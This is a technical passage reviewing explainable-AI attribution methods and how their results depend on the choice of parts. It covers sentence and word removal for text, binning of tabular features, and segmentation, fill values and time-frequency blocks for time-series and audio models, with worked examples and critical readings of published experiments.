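Removing long parts, such as whole sentences, keeps the text readable and takes few queries, but it can't identify the word that mattered. One compromise is to score the sentences first and then score only the words in the highest-scoring sentences. For a text with 98 sentences of 25 words each, removing the words one at a time takes 2,450 queries. Removing the sentences one at a time, and then each word in the top three, takes 173.

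Rychener and colleagues point out that this approach solves only the problem of heavy computation, because the second step again gives the model sentences with missing words. However, only one sentence at a time is affected. AttriBoT also works through a hierarchy of parts and uses other shortcuts.

The search can miss evidence at the first step. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero and the search never tests their words. Random removals, as in ContextCite, avoid this because they sometimes remove both sentences. They don't help when a sentence contains praise and a complaint that cancel out. ShapBPT has the same weakness when it decides which image regions to split.

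It may become less necessary to use long parts just to save queries. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, present an algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out scores of a prompt at once. It fades tokens out gradually instead of deleting them, by weakening the attention they receive, and uses derivatives of the output to estimate what full removal would do. For an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, the number of model evaluations grows as

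$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon},$$

however long the prompt is. An error ten times smaller takes about 14 times as many evaluations. The algorithm also works for any division of the tokens into larger parts.

The guarantee requires the model to be stable, which roughly means that the joint effects of a group of tokens shrink quickly as the group grows. Liaw and colleagues found signs of this stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary query. The algorithm needs access to the model's internals, so it can't explain a model that returns only text.

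Even exact leave-one-out scores do not solve the problem of "not bad". Removing "not" lowers the positive score from 0.7 to 0.1, and removing "bad" lowers it to 0.4, so the words get +0.6 and +0.3. These scores sum to 0.9, but the whole phrase adds only 0.20.

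## Experiments on binning tabular features

LIME may bin a numerical feature such as age only for the explanation, in which case the model still receives exact ages. A data engineer may instead bin the feature before it reaches the model, which then receives the same number for everyone in a bin. Changing LIME's bins changes only what the score measures, not the model's predictions. If the model's input bins change, the predictions can change too, so a new score may simply reflect a new prediction. Evidence about one kind of binning therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

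### Where the cuts go

Take a table of twelve people aged 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 33, 37, 41, 48, 60 and 78. Those from 33 to 60 earn more than 50,000 dollars a year and the others don't. A model has learned this imperfectly. For "high income" it outputs 0.1 for everyone up to 33, 0.6 from 37 to 60, and 0.3 at 78. (All these numbers are inventions.) Four common methods give these three bins:

| Method | What it looks at | Cuts | Ages in the 37-year-old's bin |
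|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | Ages | 25 and 39 | 26, 28, 33, 37 |
| Equal width | Lowest and highest age | 38 and 58 | All eight from 18 to 37 |
| Entropy | Ages and true incomes | 30.5 and 69 | 33, 37, 41, 48, 60 |
| Tree on the model's output | Ages and outputs | 35 and 69 | 37, 41, 48, 60 |

Quantile bins hold equal numbers of rows, while equal-width bins divide the feature's range into equal intervals. One extreme value therefore moves every equal-width cut. If the oldest person were 98 instead of 78, the cuts would be about 45 and 71, and the 41-year-old would fall in the same bin as the 37-year-old.

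Entropy measures how mixed a group's labels are. With two labels, it is 0 when all rows agree and 1 when they split evenly. The algorithm tries every possible cut, keeps the one that leaves the lowest average entropy, and repeats this inside the resulting groups. For the twelve people, the entropy starts at 0.98. A cut at 30.5 puts six low earners on one side, and five high earners and one low earner on the other, which lowers the average to 0.33. A tree fitted to the model's output works the same way, but groups rows by similar outputs instead of similar labels. The two methods choose different cuts here because incomes rise between 28 and 33, while the model's output rises only after 33. For explaining the model, 35 is the better cut.

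All four methods can set the bins once and reuse them for every person. Sokol and Flach object to this, comparing it to cutting one photograph into superpixels and then laying the same outlines over unrelated photographs.

The R package localModel avoids the problem because, as Garreau and von Luxburg note, it sets the bins separately for each instance. It takes the cuts from the model's response curve, which shows how the output changes as one feature varies and the person's other features stay fixed. If the curve for the 37-year-old jumps at 35, localModel cuts there. For someone with less education, the curve might jump at 45. The bins then suit each explanation, but an analyst can't directly compare the two age scores because they refer to different ranges. The curve is also computed with the other features fixed, whereas the surrogate is fitted to rows in which they all vary.

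### LIME's bins on bullet scans

A gun barrel leaves fine scratches on the raised strips, called lands, of each bullet it fires. In *Visual Diagnostics of a Model Explainer*, Goode and Hofmann examined LIME's explanations of a random forest that uses these scratches to predict whether two bullets came from the same gun. The forest has 300 trees and nine features, which measure how similar the scratches on two lands are. In *Visual Diagnostics for a Model Explainer*, Goode (2019) says that the forest matched every bullet in its original test correctly, and that explaining its predictions matters partly because a jury may have to understand them.

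*Using LIME to Interpret a Random Forest Model*, a poster on the same forest, shows why the diagnostics were needed. The forest had classified a matching pair of lands as a non-match, but LIME's default bins produced features that supported a match. The other three sampling methods in the R package also gave strange results. Such scores can be consistent with the forest's prediction, since the intercept can outweigh them, but LIME's surrogate often fit poorly at the pair it was explaining. For a simpler forest with two features, the surrogate gave one pair a 0.71 probability of "no match", while the forest gave 1.00.

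Goode and Hofmann then tried two to six bins per feature and four ways of placing the cuts: quantiles, equal widths, a tree fitted to the forest's output, and a tree fitted to the true matches. To compare them, they computed

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(x_k) - g_k(\mathbf{1})\big)^2,$$

where $x_k$ is the $k$-th pair of lands and $g_k(\mathbf{1})$ is its surrogate's output with every part present. This error concerns only the explained pairs, while local R² concerns the perturbed rows around them.

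The bins ranked differently on error and R². The tree-based bins usually had the lowest error, and three equal-width bins also did well. But the tree-based bins had the lowest average R², and two quantile bins had the highest. R² was very low for every binning method, so the surrogates captured little of the variation in the forest's predictions on the perturbed rows.

Quantile bins suited these data poorly because matches are rare. Two bullets from the same gun give 36 pairs of lands, of which only six match, and bullets from different guns give no matches. At least a third of the rows in any top quartile must therefore be non-matches. For the feature that measures how closely two scratch patterns correlate, the quartile cuts were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.35. Most values were low, so everything from 0.35 to the maximum of 0.98 shared one bin. Two equal-width bins would have cut at 0.50. With quantile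 bins, the surrogates never gave an explained pair a match score above 0.6, while the forest's scores went up to 1.

The choice of bins also changed which feature LIME ranked first. Goode and Hofmann measured how often the top feature stayed the same as the number of bins went from two to six. Quantile bins were the most consistent, but their agreement was only slight to fair. With equal-width bins, nearly all pairs had the same top feature at any given number of bins. Goode and Hofmann suspected that such explanations describe the forest as a whole instead of the individual prediction. That is plausible, but a forest that really relies on one feature for every prediction would produce the same pattern.

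Seed noise doesn't seem to explain these differences. Ten reruns of each setting produced an average of between one and about two different top features per pair. The comparison is rough because the researchers used a different measure for the number of bins.

The study has no known correct answer, so we can't tell which bins revealed what the forest used. But it does show that an explanation from a single setting may reflect that setting rather than the forest. Goode and Hofmann (2021), in *Visual diagnostics of an explainer model*, developed the plots into general tools for assessing LIME. The R package *goodekat/limeaid* (Goode, 2021) runs LIME under several settings and draws the plots.

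### Quartile bins against decision trees

Sokol and Flach compared quartile bins with decision trees on two classification datasets (wines and breast tumours) and two regression datasets (Boston house prices and diabetes progression). Both methods divide the feature space into boxes. Quartile binning cuts every feature into four, while a tree makes one box per leaf and uses the target to choose where to cut.

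For classes, they scored each box $H$ by its Gini impurity,

$$G(H) = \sum_c p_c\,(1-p_c),$$

where $p_c$ is the share of rows in the box that belong to class $c$. A box with eight wines of one kind and two of another has an impurity of 0.32, and a box with only one kind has 0. For numerical targets, they used the average squared distance from the box's mean. They then averaged over the boxes, with more weight for boxes that hold more rows.

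Trees reached the same purity with fewer boxes. On the house prices, a tree with 80 leaves did better than quartile bins that used 441 boxes. On the diabetes data, the tree needed 224 leaves, while the quartile bins used 428 boxes. In a second comparison, Sokol and Flach fitted a separate tree to the neighbourhood of each row and merged the quartile boxes as LIME does, distinguishing only between values inside and outside that row's bin. The trees had a larger advantage in this comparison.

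The experiment's design partly explains the result, because the tree algorithm chooses cuts to lower this same score and the researchers scored each tree on its training rows. The house-price data have 506 rows, so the 441 quartile boxes hold little more than one row each on average, and a row alone in its box has an error of zero. Much of the quartile bins' apparent purity on that dataset comes from such rows, which is a better argument against quartile boxes than the comparison itself.

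Sokol and Flach ran the experiment without a model, using the true classes and values in place of predictions, and expected this to make no difference. It probably doesn't affect the general point that trees adapt to a target, but it may affect the explanation of a particular model, as the cuts at 30.5 and 35 showed.

The gain is also hard to transfer to LIME. A leaf might combine conditions on two features, such as being over 35 and having a degree, but LIME's presence vector has one entry per feature and none for the combination. Sokol and Flach therefore recommend using the tree itself as the surrogate, since it can explain a prediction by showing a change that would alter it. Their experiment supports that proposal more than it supports any particular bins for LIME, because they didn't compute any attributions.

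### Binning age before the model receives it

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) studied the effect of binning features before they enter the model. Hwang and colleagues had already shown that such preprocessing can change SHAP explanations. Patel added LIME explanations for the same people and a check against variation between random seeds.

Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on 32,561 people from UCI Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census. The forest used 12 features to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. Patel then froze it and had a program replace each person's age with the midpoint of its bin before each prediction. The program used 3, 5 or 10 bins, of equal width or equal count. With equal-width bins, the forest receives a 37-year-old's age as 29.2 with 3 bins, 38.9 with 5 and 35.3 with 10.

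Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 test rows each time. KernelSHAP used 1,500 combinations of features and LIME used 5,000 perturbed rows.

LIME's own binning was off. With it on, LIME would have cut age into quartiles in every version, including the one with exact ages, and the experiment would have compared binned ages with binned ages. Without the bins, LIME fits a straight line through the numbers, so its score for age is a slope, the change in output per standard deviation of age. KernelSHAP's score is an amount of probability, so to compare the explainers, Patel divided each score by the total size of all twelve scores in the explanation.

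To measure seed noise, Patel ran each explainer several times on the exact ages and recorded how much the age score changed between runs. The median change was 0.0003 for KernelSHAP and 0.0022 for LIME. The table shows the median change caused by binning as a multiple of each explainer's seed noise, with the scores in their original units.

| Bins for age | KernelSHAP | LIME | Predicted class changes | Large KernelSHAP change, same class |
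|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, quantile | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, quantile | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, quantile | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

KernelSHAP's age score changed by more than its seed noise in all six versions, and LIME's did in two. "Large" in the last column means larger than 95% of the changes between reruns. The forest seemed almost unaffected. Between one and seven of the 120 predicted classes changed. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the forest ranks high earners above low earners, was 0.914 with exact ages and never fell below 0.910 with binned ages. A team that checked only accuracy after binning age would have missed the change in most people's KernelSHAP explanations.

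### How to read the multiples

The multiple of 59 corresponds to a change of only 0.0215, or about two percentage points of probability. The multiple is high because KernelSHAP's noise is low. With 12 features there are only 4,096 combinations, and if KernelSHAP had used all of them with a fixed set of background rows, the noise would have been zero and the multiple infinite. The multiple therefore doesn't measure how large the change is. With three equal-width bins, the change was about 5% of the total attribution for KernelSHAP and 1% for LIME.

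LIME's low multiples also depend on the number of samples. KernelSHAP averaged each of its 1,500 combinations over 40 background rows, so it used 60,000 model outputs per explanation, while LIME used 5,000. If LIME had used 60,000, its noise should have fallen by a factor of about 3.5. The change from binning would then have exceeded the noise in four versions instead of two, but with ten bins it would still have been smaller. The number of versions that exceed the noise also depends on the units. When attributions were divided by total attribution, only three equal-width bins produced a change clearly larger than LIME's noise.

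Binning can have a real effect even when the multiple is below 1. Patel compared exact with binned ages using the same seed, so LIME drew the same perturbed rows in both runs and most of the noise cancelled out. The reruns that measured the noise used different seeds. A multiple of 0.6 therefore describes a real effect that someone comparing two ordinary LIME runs couldn't have noticed. Fixing the seed is an easy way to find such effects, and rerunning with new seeds shows whether they are large enough to matter to a user.

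### Why KernelSHAP moved more than LIME

Patel offers three possible reasons and can't decide between them. LIME's noise may hide an effect of similar size. KernelSHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so any change in the output has to appear in some score, while LIME's intercept can absorb it. LIME also fits its line to exact ages even when the forest receives binned ones, which may smooth out the steps.

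The smoothing can be strong, as a small example shows. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 0 to 90 and a model outputs age divided by 100. The average output is 0.45, so a 37-year-old's Shapley value for age is 0.37 − 0.45 = −0.08. With three equal bins, the model receives the bin's midpoint, which is 15, 45 or 75. The average output is still 0.45, but the 37-year-old now counts as 45, so the Shapley value is 0. The slope of LIME's line, fitted without distance weights, falls by a ninth, from 0.0100 to 0.0089 per year. With $k$ bins the slope is multiplied by $1 - 1/k^2$, so ten bins reduce it by only 1%.

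LIME is stable in this example because its line describes a trend across all ages and hardly depends on how the model treats this person, so the stability doesn't count in its favor. KernelSHAP's change is justified, since the model does treat the person as average.

The choice of midpoints also mattered. With five equal-width bins, when Patel replaced each bin with the median age of the people in it, KernelSHAP's change rose from 0.9% to 1.2% of the total attribution, and LIME's fell from 0.26% to 0.05%. Reporting only that age was "in five bins" therefore omits a setting that can alter the effect on LIME by a factor of about five.

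### Representation or a different input

Patel proves that the KernelSHAP results have a second reading. Let $q$ be the program that replaces an age with its midpoint, and let $B$ be the background rows. Then

$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f \circ q,\ x,\ B) = \text{KernelSHAP}(f,\ q(x),\ q(B)).$$

The left side is the explanation of a forest with binning attached, for a person aged 37. The right side is the explanation of the original forest for the same person with their age binned to 29.2, against a background of people whose ages are also binned. The two sides are equal because KernelSHAP only mixes the person's values with those of background rows, and binning affects only the age, so it can come before or after the mixing. Patel checked this on 12 people and found a difference of exactly zero. For LIME the two sides differ slightly, because LIME draws its perturbed rows from the exact ages.

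A changed score may therefore mean only that the forest responds differently to 29.2 than to 37. The experiment can't separate this from an effect of the representation, and adding people or seeds wouldn't help. Patel suggests that a clean test would need to change the representation while keeping the model's output the same on every perturbed row. But as long as the explainer still receives exact ages, such a test couldn't detect any difference in scores. With a fixed seed, both explainers compute their scores from the outputs on those rows, so identical outputs give identical scores.

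The study is still useful in practice because it shows how far explanations can drift after preprocessing that passes the usual checks. With three equal-width bins, the typical change in the age score was about four times the typical change in the predicted probability (0.0215 versus 0.0052). KernelSHAP's scores and the average prediction must sum to the predicted probability, so the rest of the change in the age score must be offset by changes in the average prediction or in the scores of features that were left unchanged.

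Patel also trained a second forest on ages in five quantile bins. The changes were about twice as large as with the frozen forest. Some of that may come from training alone, and retraining a forest on exact ages would show how much. All these numbers come from one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so the multiples in particular shouldn't be expected to hold elsewhere.

### What rankings and R² miss

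A reader who looked only at the order of the features would have concluded that binning was harmless. The median Spearman correlation between the rankings with exact and binned ages was at least 0.979, and the top three features were typically the same. But with twelve features, this correlation can hardly register a change in one of them. It equals

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{1716},$$

where $d$ is the number of places each feature moves. If age swaps places with its neighbour, the correlation is 0.993. If age moves two places, it is 0.979. Those are the medians Patel found for KernelSHAP with three and five bins. Even if age fell from fourth place to eighth, the correlation would be 0.93, which most readers would call stable. Age's own rank is more informative. With three equal-width bins, it changed for 80% of people under KernelSHAP and 62% under LIME.

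LIME's rankings agreed less between two runs on exact ages (0.944) than between exact and binned ages (at least 0.986). New random rows change all twelve scores, and weak features easily swap ranks, while binning with a fixed seed mainly affects one score. The higher agreement therefore doesn't mean that binning makes the rankings more stable.

Local fidelity was no better at detecting the change. LIME's median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every version, even the one where the age score clearly changed. The surrogate fitted the forest with binned ages about as well as the forest with exact ages. KernelSHAP's scores always added up almost perfectly because the method constructs them that way.

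Median R² rose to about 0.62 when Patel switched LIME's own quartile bins back on. A bin can follow a jump in the forest's output better than a straight line can, which may explain part of the rise. But the switch also changes how LIME draws its perturbed rows, so the two R² values describe fits to different rows. The age score also changes from a slope to the effect of belonging to one age group, so an analyst who chose the setting with the higher R² would get a better fit but answer a different question.

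## Experiments on time series and audio segments

Explainers for signals usually score segments, which are stretches of consecutive readings. Using LIME or SHAP to score each reading in a heartbeat recording as a separate table column would be of little use, because a recording can have thousands of readings and each one, like a single pixel, hardly affects the model's output. Neighbouring readings are also closely related, so replacing one with an average value can create a spike that no heart produces, while replacing it with a value that fits between its neighbours changes almost nothing.

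### Ways to cut a signal

A vibration sensor records one knock in twelve readings: 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Three equal windows cover readings 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12, so the knock is split between the first two. If a model outputs 1 only when both 6s are present, and removed readings are set to 0, LIME gives the first two windows a weight of 0.5 each, as it did for the shape that spanned two superpixels.

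Error-minimising segments avoid this. The program looks for the cuts with the lowest value of

$$\sum_{\text{segments}}\ \sum_{t}\,(x_t - \bar x)^2,$$

where $x_t$ is a reading and $\bar x$ the mean of its segment. The equal windows have an error of 54. Cutting after readings 3 and 5 lowers it to 0, and the knock becomes one part with a score of 1. This is a form of change-point detection, a branch of statistics that looks for moments when a signal starts to behave differently. Faster versions split the series at the best single point and repeat, or start with many short segments and merge them.

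In *TS-MULE*, Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021) adapted LIME to models that forecast a time series, and added several more ways of cutting:

- Exponential windows grow by a factor of about 2.7 from one to the next, with the longest at the end. The most recent readings, which often matter most in a forecast, therefore share one large part.
- Symbolic segments come from SAX, a method that replaces each reading with a letter for its range of values. A new segment starts whenever the letter changes. The knock gives "aaaccaaaaaaa" and the same three segments as before, but a noisy signal that hovers between two ranges would break into many tiny pieces.
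- Matrix-profile segments depend on repetition. For every window of a fixed length, the program finds the most similar window elsewhere in the series and records the distance. The distance is small for a regular heartbeat and large for an irregular one. The "slopes" version cuts where this distance changes most steeply, and the "bins" versions group stretches with similar distances.

NNSegment, part of the LIMESegment method, also compares windows. According to a University of Würzburg lecture, it links each window to the one it correlates with most and joins neighbouring windows that are linked to each other. It then compares the ratio of mean to standard deviation on either side of a window and merges the window with the side it resembles more, repeating this until it reaches the number of segments the user requested.

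None of these methods uses the output of the model being explained. As with bins based on true incomes, the cuts may fall where the data change rather than where the model's response changes.

### What replaces a segment

Most models need a value at every time step, so a removed segment must be filled with replacement values. Some ways of choosing these values have no close counterpart in images or text.

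| Fill | What replaces the segment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 at every reading | Zero may be an extreme value, such as 0 °C in a heated room |
| Global mean | The average of all readings in all background series | A flat line with jumps at both ends |
| Local mean | The average of the background series at the same moment | Events that happen at different times blur together |
| Segment mean | The segment's own average | The level of the signal remains |
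| Noise | Random values with a typical mean and spread | Rapid fluctuations that the model may respond to |
| Straight line | A line between the readings at the two ends | It may restore a steady trend |
| Another series | The same stretch of a different recording | It adds real evidence, possibly for another class |

*timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) recommends replacing a segment with one from another recording, because no artificial fill is completely free of information. Suppose the original recording shows a person pointing and the replacement comes from a recording of a person drawing a gun. The scores then show how the model tells these two recordings apart. Where the two gestures look alike, a segment scores close to zero even if the model needs it to recognise pointing. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore average the scores over several replacement series, separately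 for each class so that the most common class doesn't dominate.

Filling segments with their mean works badly when the cuts are chosen to minimise error, because that error is exactly the total squared change to the signal when the fill replaces all the segments. In the sensor example, the mean of the knock segment is 6, so filling it with its mean changes nothing, and the segment scores 0 although the model depends on it entirely.

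Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, tested five fills on a network that predicts how long an aircraft engine will last. The data came from a NASA simulation. Each of the 256 test inputs had 20 channels of 160 readings, or 3,200 values. In the table, stability measures whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and selectivity measures how much the prediction error grows as the highest-scoring readings are removed. Higher is better for both.

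| Fill | LIME, stability | LIME, selectivity | SHAP, stability | SHAP, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| One | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Segment mean | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Normal noise | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Uniform noise | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.58 |

On selectivity, the choice of fill value made a larger difference than the choice between LIME and SHAP, and zero did best. But the researchers had rescaled each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a fill of zero is the channel's average and a fill of one is one standard deviation above it. The result therefore does not support filling raw sensor data with zeros. The selectivity test may also favour zero, because the article's example of how the test removes readings is setting them to zero.

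Identical inputs always got identical explanations with a fill of zero or one, but almost never with the segment mean, although a mean involves no randomness. The article doesn't explain this, so the segment mean's low scores can't yet be attributed to the fill alone. Solís-Martín and colleagues also used both equal windows and error-minimising segments, but they didn't publish separate scores for the two.

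### Early comparisons of the cuts

Schlegel and colleagues compared their segmentations on three datasets and three kinds of neural network. They replaced the highest-scoring readings, measured how much the forecast error increased, and divided that by the increase after changing readings at random. A ratio above 1 means the explanation does better than chance.

When segments were replaced with zeros, equal windows worked well on inputs of 24 steps, and the matrix-profile slopes did better on inputs of 72 steps. The short inputs were all air-quality data and the long ones all road traffic, so the difference may come from the kind of data rather than the length. For one of the networks on the traffic data, none of the segmentations seemed to work, which Schlegel and colleagues attribute to that network's poor forecasts. They call the results preliminary and recommend equal windows as a starting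 point.

They had planned to run such tests by replacing every reading whose score exceeded a fixed threshold. But the number of segments changed the distribution of the scores, and therefore how many readings exceeded the threshold, so they had to rescale the scores before they could compare segmentations.

Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, replaced three components of LIME. NNSegment divides the series into segments. LIMESegment fills a removed segment with a background signal containing only a frequency that persists through the whole series. It bases each altered series' weight on its distance from the original after allowing for stretching in time, while LIME on images only counts the missing parts. Sivill and Flach report that LIMESegment outperforms earlier versions of LIME for time series on a variety of classification tasks. Since the segments, fill and weights all changed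 together, this overall gain doesn't show what better segments contribute.

### The number of segments or the place of the cuts

Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of ways to divide a time series into segments, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*. They tested equal-length windows and seven change-point methods, including NNSegment, on five datasets with four classifiers. The series ranged in length from 150 readings of a hand's position to 4,767 readings of a star's brightness.

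For most pairs of dataset and classifier, the segmentation method hardly affected the quality of the explanations. Equal windows did at least as well as the other methods and take almost no computation. Papadeas and colleagues conclude that equal windows are the best default and that the number of segments matters more than the segmentation method.

None of the article's tables or charts compares different numbers of segments, so a reader can't check the claim that the number matters more. The claim about equal windows has clear support, but this is partly because the change-point methods often returned segments of nearly equal length. The comparison therefore can't show much about how well-placed cuts affect the results.

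The star data were the main exception. Three of the change-point methods divided them into very long and very short segments. For one network, a ResNet, with the explainer's fill set to zero, these three did worse than the others when the test corrupted the high-scoring readings with noise, but better when it replaced them with the global mean. Whether uneven segments beat equal windows therefore depended on how the test altered the readings.

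Other studies give some evidence that the number of slices matters. The survey of astronomical spectra, which varied it, found problems at both extremes. Mujkanovic and colleagues show a series in which using many short slices gave high scores to two rising slopes, while using a few long ones gave a misleading picture. But neither study compared the effect of changing the number of slices with that of moving the cuts, so nobody has yet shown which matters more in general.

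When segments differ in length, it also matters how a segment's score is passed on to its readings. Suppose a segment of 60 readings scores 0.30 and one of 5 readings scores 0.20. If every reading inherits its segment's score, the long segment ranks first, and its readings' scores add up to 18 instead of 0.30. Papadeas and colleagues divide the score by the segment's length, so the readings get 0.005 and 0.04 and the short segment ranks first. Dividing by length raised the test scores in the vast majority of cases, most of all on the datasets with uneven segments, and made practically no difference for equal windows. Part of the gain comes from the design of the tests, which remove a certain share of the readings at a time and so favor short segments with large effects.

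The choice of fill also mattered little in most cases. But for the MiniRocket classifier on the hand movements, the average of the training series scored better on one test and zeros scored better on the other. In the second test, when the explainer used the average as its fill, the classifier's accuracy fell slightly and then rose again as more of the series was corrupted, which violates the test's assumption.

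In a recording with several channels, a segment can cover one channel or all of them. NNSegment cuts each channel separately. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) instead combines groups of related channels with segments of time, so one part might be the pressure sensors during the first minute. On one example from each of four datasets, its scores changed little when the researchers swapped the background data ten times, while KernelSHAP's changed most. Larger parts may well average out some of the fill's influence, but four examples are weak evidence, and a map in which many readings share one score can look stable because it has less detail.

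### Learned shapelets

A shapelet is a short pattern that distinguishes the classes in a dataset, such as the sharp spike in each heartbeat. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, use shapelets to decide where the segments go. Their method, ShapeX, works as follows:

1. Train a small set of patterns that help to predict the label, resemble real stretches of the data and differ from each other.
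2. Slide each pattern along the series to be explained and measure how well it matches at every reading.
3. Make a segment from the readings where the match exceeds a threshold.
4. Fill removed segments with a straight line between their ends, and compute a Shapley value for each segment, using only combinations with connected segments to save time.

The fill, as the formulas define it, replaces any reading that matches no shapelet, even when all the segments are present. If the model relies on such readings, no part receives a score for them.

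Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on heartbeat recordings in which the medically important spikes are marked. The table's first column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when every marked reading scores higher than every unmarked one. The second column summarises the share of marked readings that the explanation finds. TimeX++ was the strongest of the other methods.

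| Explanation of the heartbeat classifier | Precision-recall area | Recall area |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeX | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ShapeX with zeros as the fill | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Match with the shapelets, used directly as the score | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| ShapeX with shapelets from another method | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| TimeX++ | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Replacing the shapelets lowered the scores far more than replacing the fill did. The scores here therefore depended heavily on where the segments were, unlike in the comparison of change-point methods.

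However, the third row casts doubt on what the test measures. The shapelets come from the training labels and a separate small network, so their match with the series doesn't depend on the output of the classifier being explained. The third row's score still beats TimeX++ on the first measure. A method can therefore do well by finding the spikes that distinguish the classes, whether or not the classifier uses them. ShapeX then measures the classifier's response, but the comparison with the marked spikes can't show how much that step helps the explanation describe the classifier accurately.

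Huang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on marks. They filled in the lowest-scoring readings and checked how well the classifier still performed. Across 112 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series, ShapeX did better on average than the methods it was compared with, most of which score single readings. On two datasets, the researchers also replaced the shapelet segments with equal windows of several lengths, and ShapeX did clearly better than all of these versions. This is the most direct evidence that other segments can outperform equal windows, but it comes from only two datasets and from the method's own developers.

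Huang and colleagues also call their explanations causal, because keeping or filling a segment is an intervention on the model's input. Switching off equal windows, superpixels or any other part of an input is also an intervention, so this is not a reason to prefer shapelets. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that users may have to tune the number and length of the shapelets and the threshold for each dataset.

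### What time segments cannot express

Suppose a machine hums at a constant pitch, and a model outputs 1 if it detects the hum in at least one of ten segments. Removing any single segment doesn't change the output. If LIME gives all the presence vectors equal weight, a segment matters only in the rare samples where the other nine are missing, so each one scores $1/2^9$, or about 0.002. All ten segments would look irrelevant to a reader. If LIME removed frequency ranges instead of time segments, the range that contains the hum would score 1.

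Mujkanovic and colleagues divide a series into time slices and the frequencies in each slice into bands. Each band in each slice is one part, so three slices and three bands give nine parts. For every slice, the program copies the signal and filters out the bands that the presence vector marks as removed. It then joins the copies with short cross-fades. There is a trade-off between removing a band cleanly and avoiding artefacts, so the filtered sound is never exactly the original minus one band. Removed bands can also be filled with content from another series, as segments can.

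Parts can also be statistics of the whole series rather than pieces of it. *timeXplain* includes an explanation with just two parts, the mean and the variance, for models that may rely on such statistics.

Time slices can give misleading explanations of a model that uses only frequencies. Removing a slice that contains a spike weakens certain frequencies across the whole series, which changes the output. The slice then gets a high score even though the model does not use its position in time.

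In *Time is Not Enough*, Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024) constructed data in which series in one class begin with a slow wave and end with a fast one, while in another class the fast wave comes first. Explanations based on time segments highlight the beginning and the end for both classes, so they look alike although the reasons for the two classifications are opposite. Time-frequency blocks distinguish the classes because "slow at the beginning" and "fast at the beginning" are separate parts.

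SpectralX, a framework by Chung and colleagues, applies a Fourier transform to short overlapping windows to turn a series into a grid of times and frequencies. The explainer removes cells of the grid, and an inverse transform turns the rest back into a series for the classifier. Chung and colleagues tested three classifiers on nine real UCR datasets and measured how far the class probability fell after they removed the highest-scoring part.

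| Explainer | Drop with time segments | Drop with time-frequency blocks |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.139 | 0.146 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.128 |
| RISE | 0.135 | 0.143 |
| LIMESegment | 0.148 | Not tested |

These differences are small next to the variation between classifiers, which had standard deviations of up to 0.06. Chung and colleagues argue that a tie favours the blocks, since a time segment removes everything within 16 readings and a block removes only some of the frequencies. This is reasonable, although setting a whole segment to zero also creates jumps that may lower the probability by themselves. The blocks did better on robustness, with about 69% of LIME's top eight parts staying the same after added noise, compared with 58% for time segments. But the researchers added the noise to the raw readings in one case and to the frequency grid in the other, so the two disturbances weren't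 equal.

The real datasets therefore provide only modest evidence that blocks work better on average. The constructed classes are stronger evidence for using blocks, because no choice of time segments can express the difference between these classes.

Block shape had a much larger effect. On a dataset of heart signals, Chung and colleagues doubled the length of the Fourier window from 64 to 128 readings. This made each block last twice as long but cover half the range of frequencies, so the number of blocks stayed about the same. The drop after removing the top block rose from 0.064 to 0.155 for LIME. It rose similarly for all the other explainers, which differed from each other by at most 0.011 at either length. The larger drop doesn't prove that the longer blocks explain the classifier better, because a longer block would also contain more of the signal if that signal were a steady rhythm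 in a narrow frequency band.

### Blocks of sound and separated instruments

Audio explainers started with similar blocks. SLIME, which Mishra and colleagues introduced in 2017, adapts LIME to music and can use segments of time, bands of frequency or blocks that combine the two. These blocks are easy to draw on a spectrogram, which shows the frequencies in a sound over time, but they are harder to interpret by ear. A singer and a guitar often share the same frequencies at the same moment, so one block can contain both and give them a single score.

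*audioLIME* (2020) instead uses a recording's sources, such as the vocals or the drums, as parts. A source-separation program estimates what each source in the finished recording sounds like alone. To switch off the vocals, audioLIME leaves them out of the mix. It can also cut each source into segments of time, so four sources and five segments give 20 parts. The main reason for this design is to let users listen to the highest-scoring parts.

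The researchers compared audioLIME with SLIME on two systems that assign tags to music. They kept only a fixed number of parts from each explanation and checked whether the system still produced the same tag. audioLIME did better than both SLIME and a baseline. This test favours large parts, as it does with object masks in images, and one audioLIME source may carry far more of the sound than one SLIME block.

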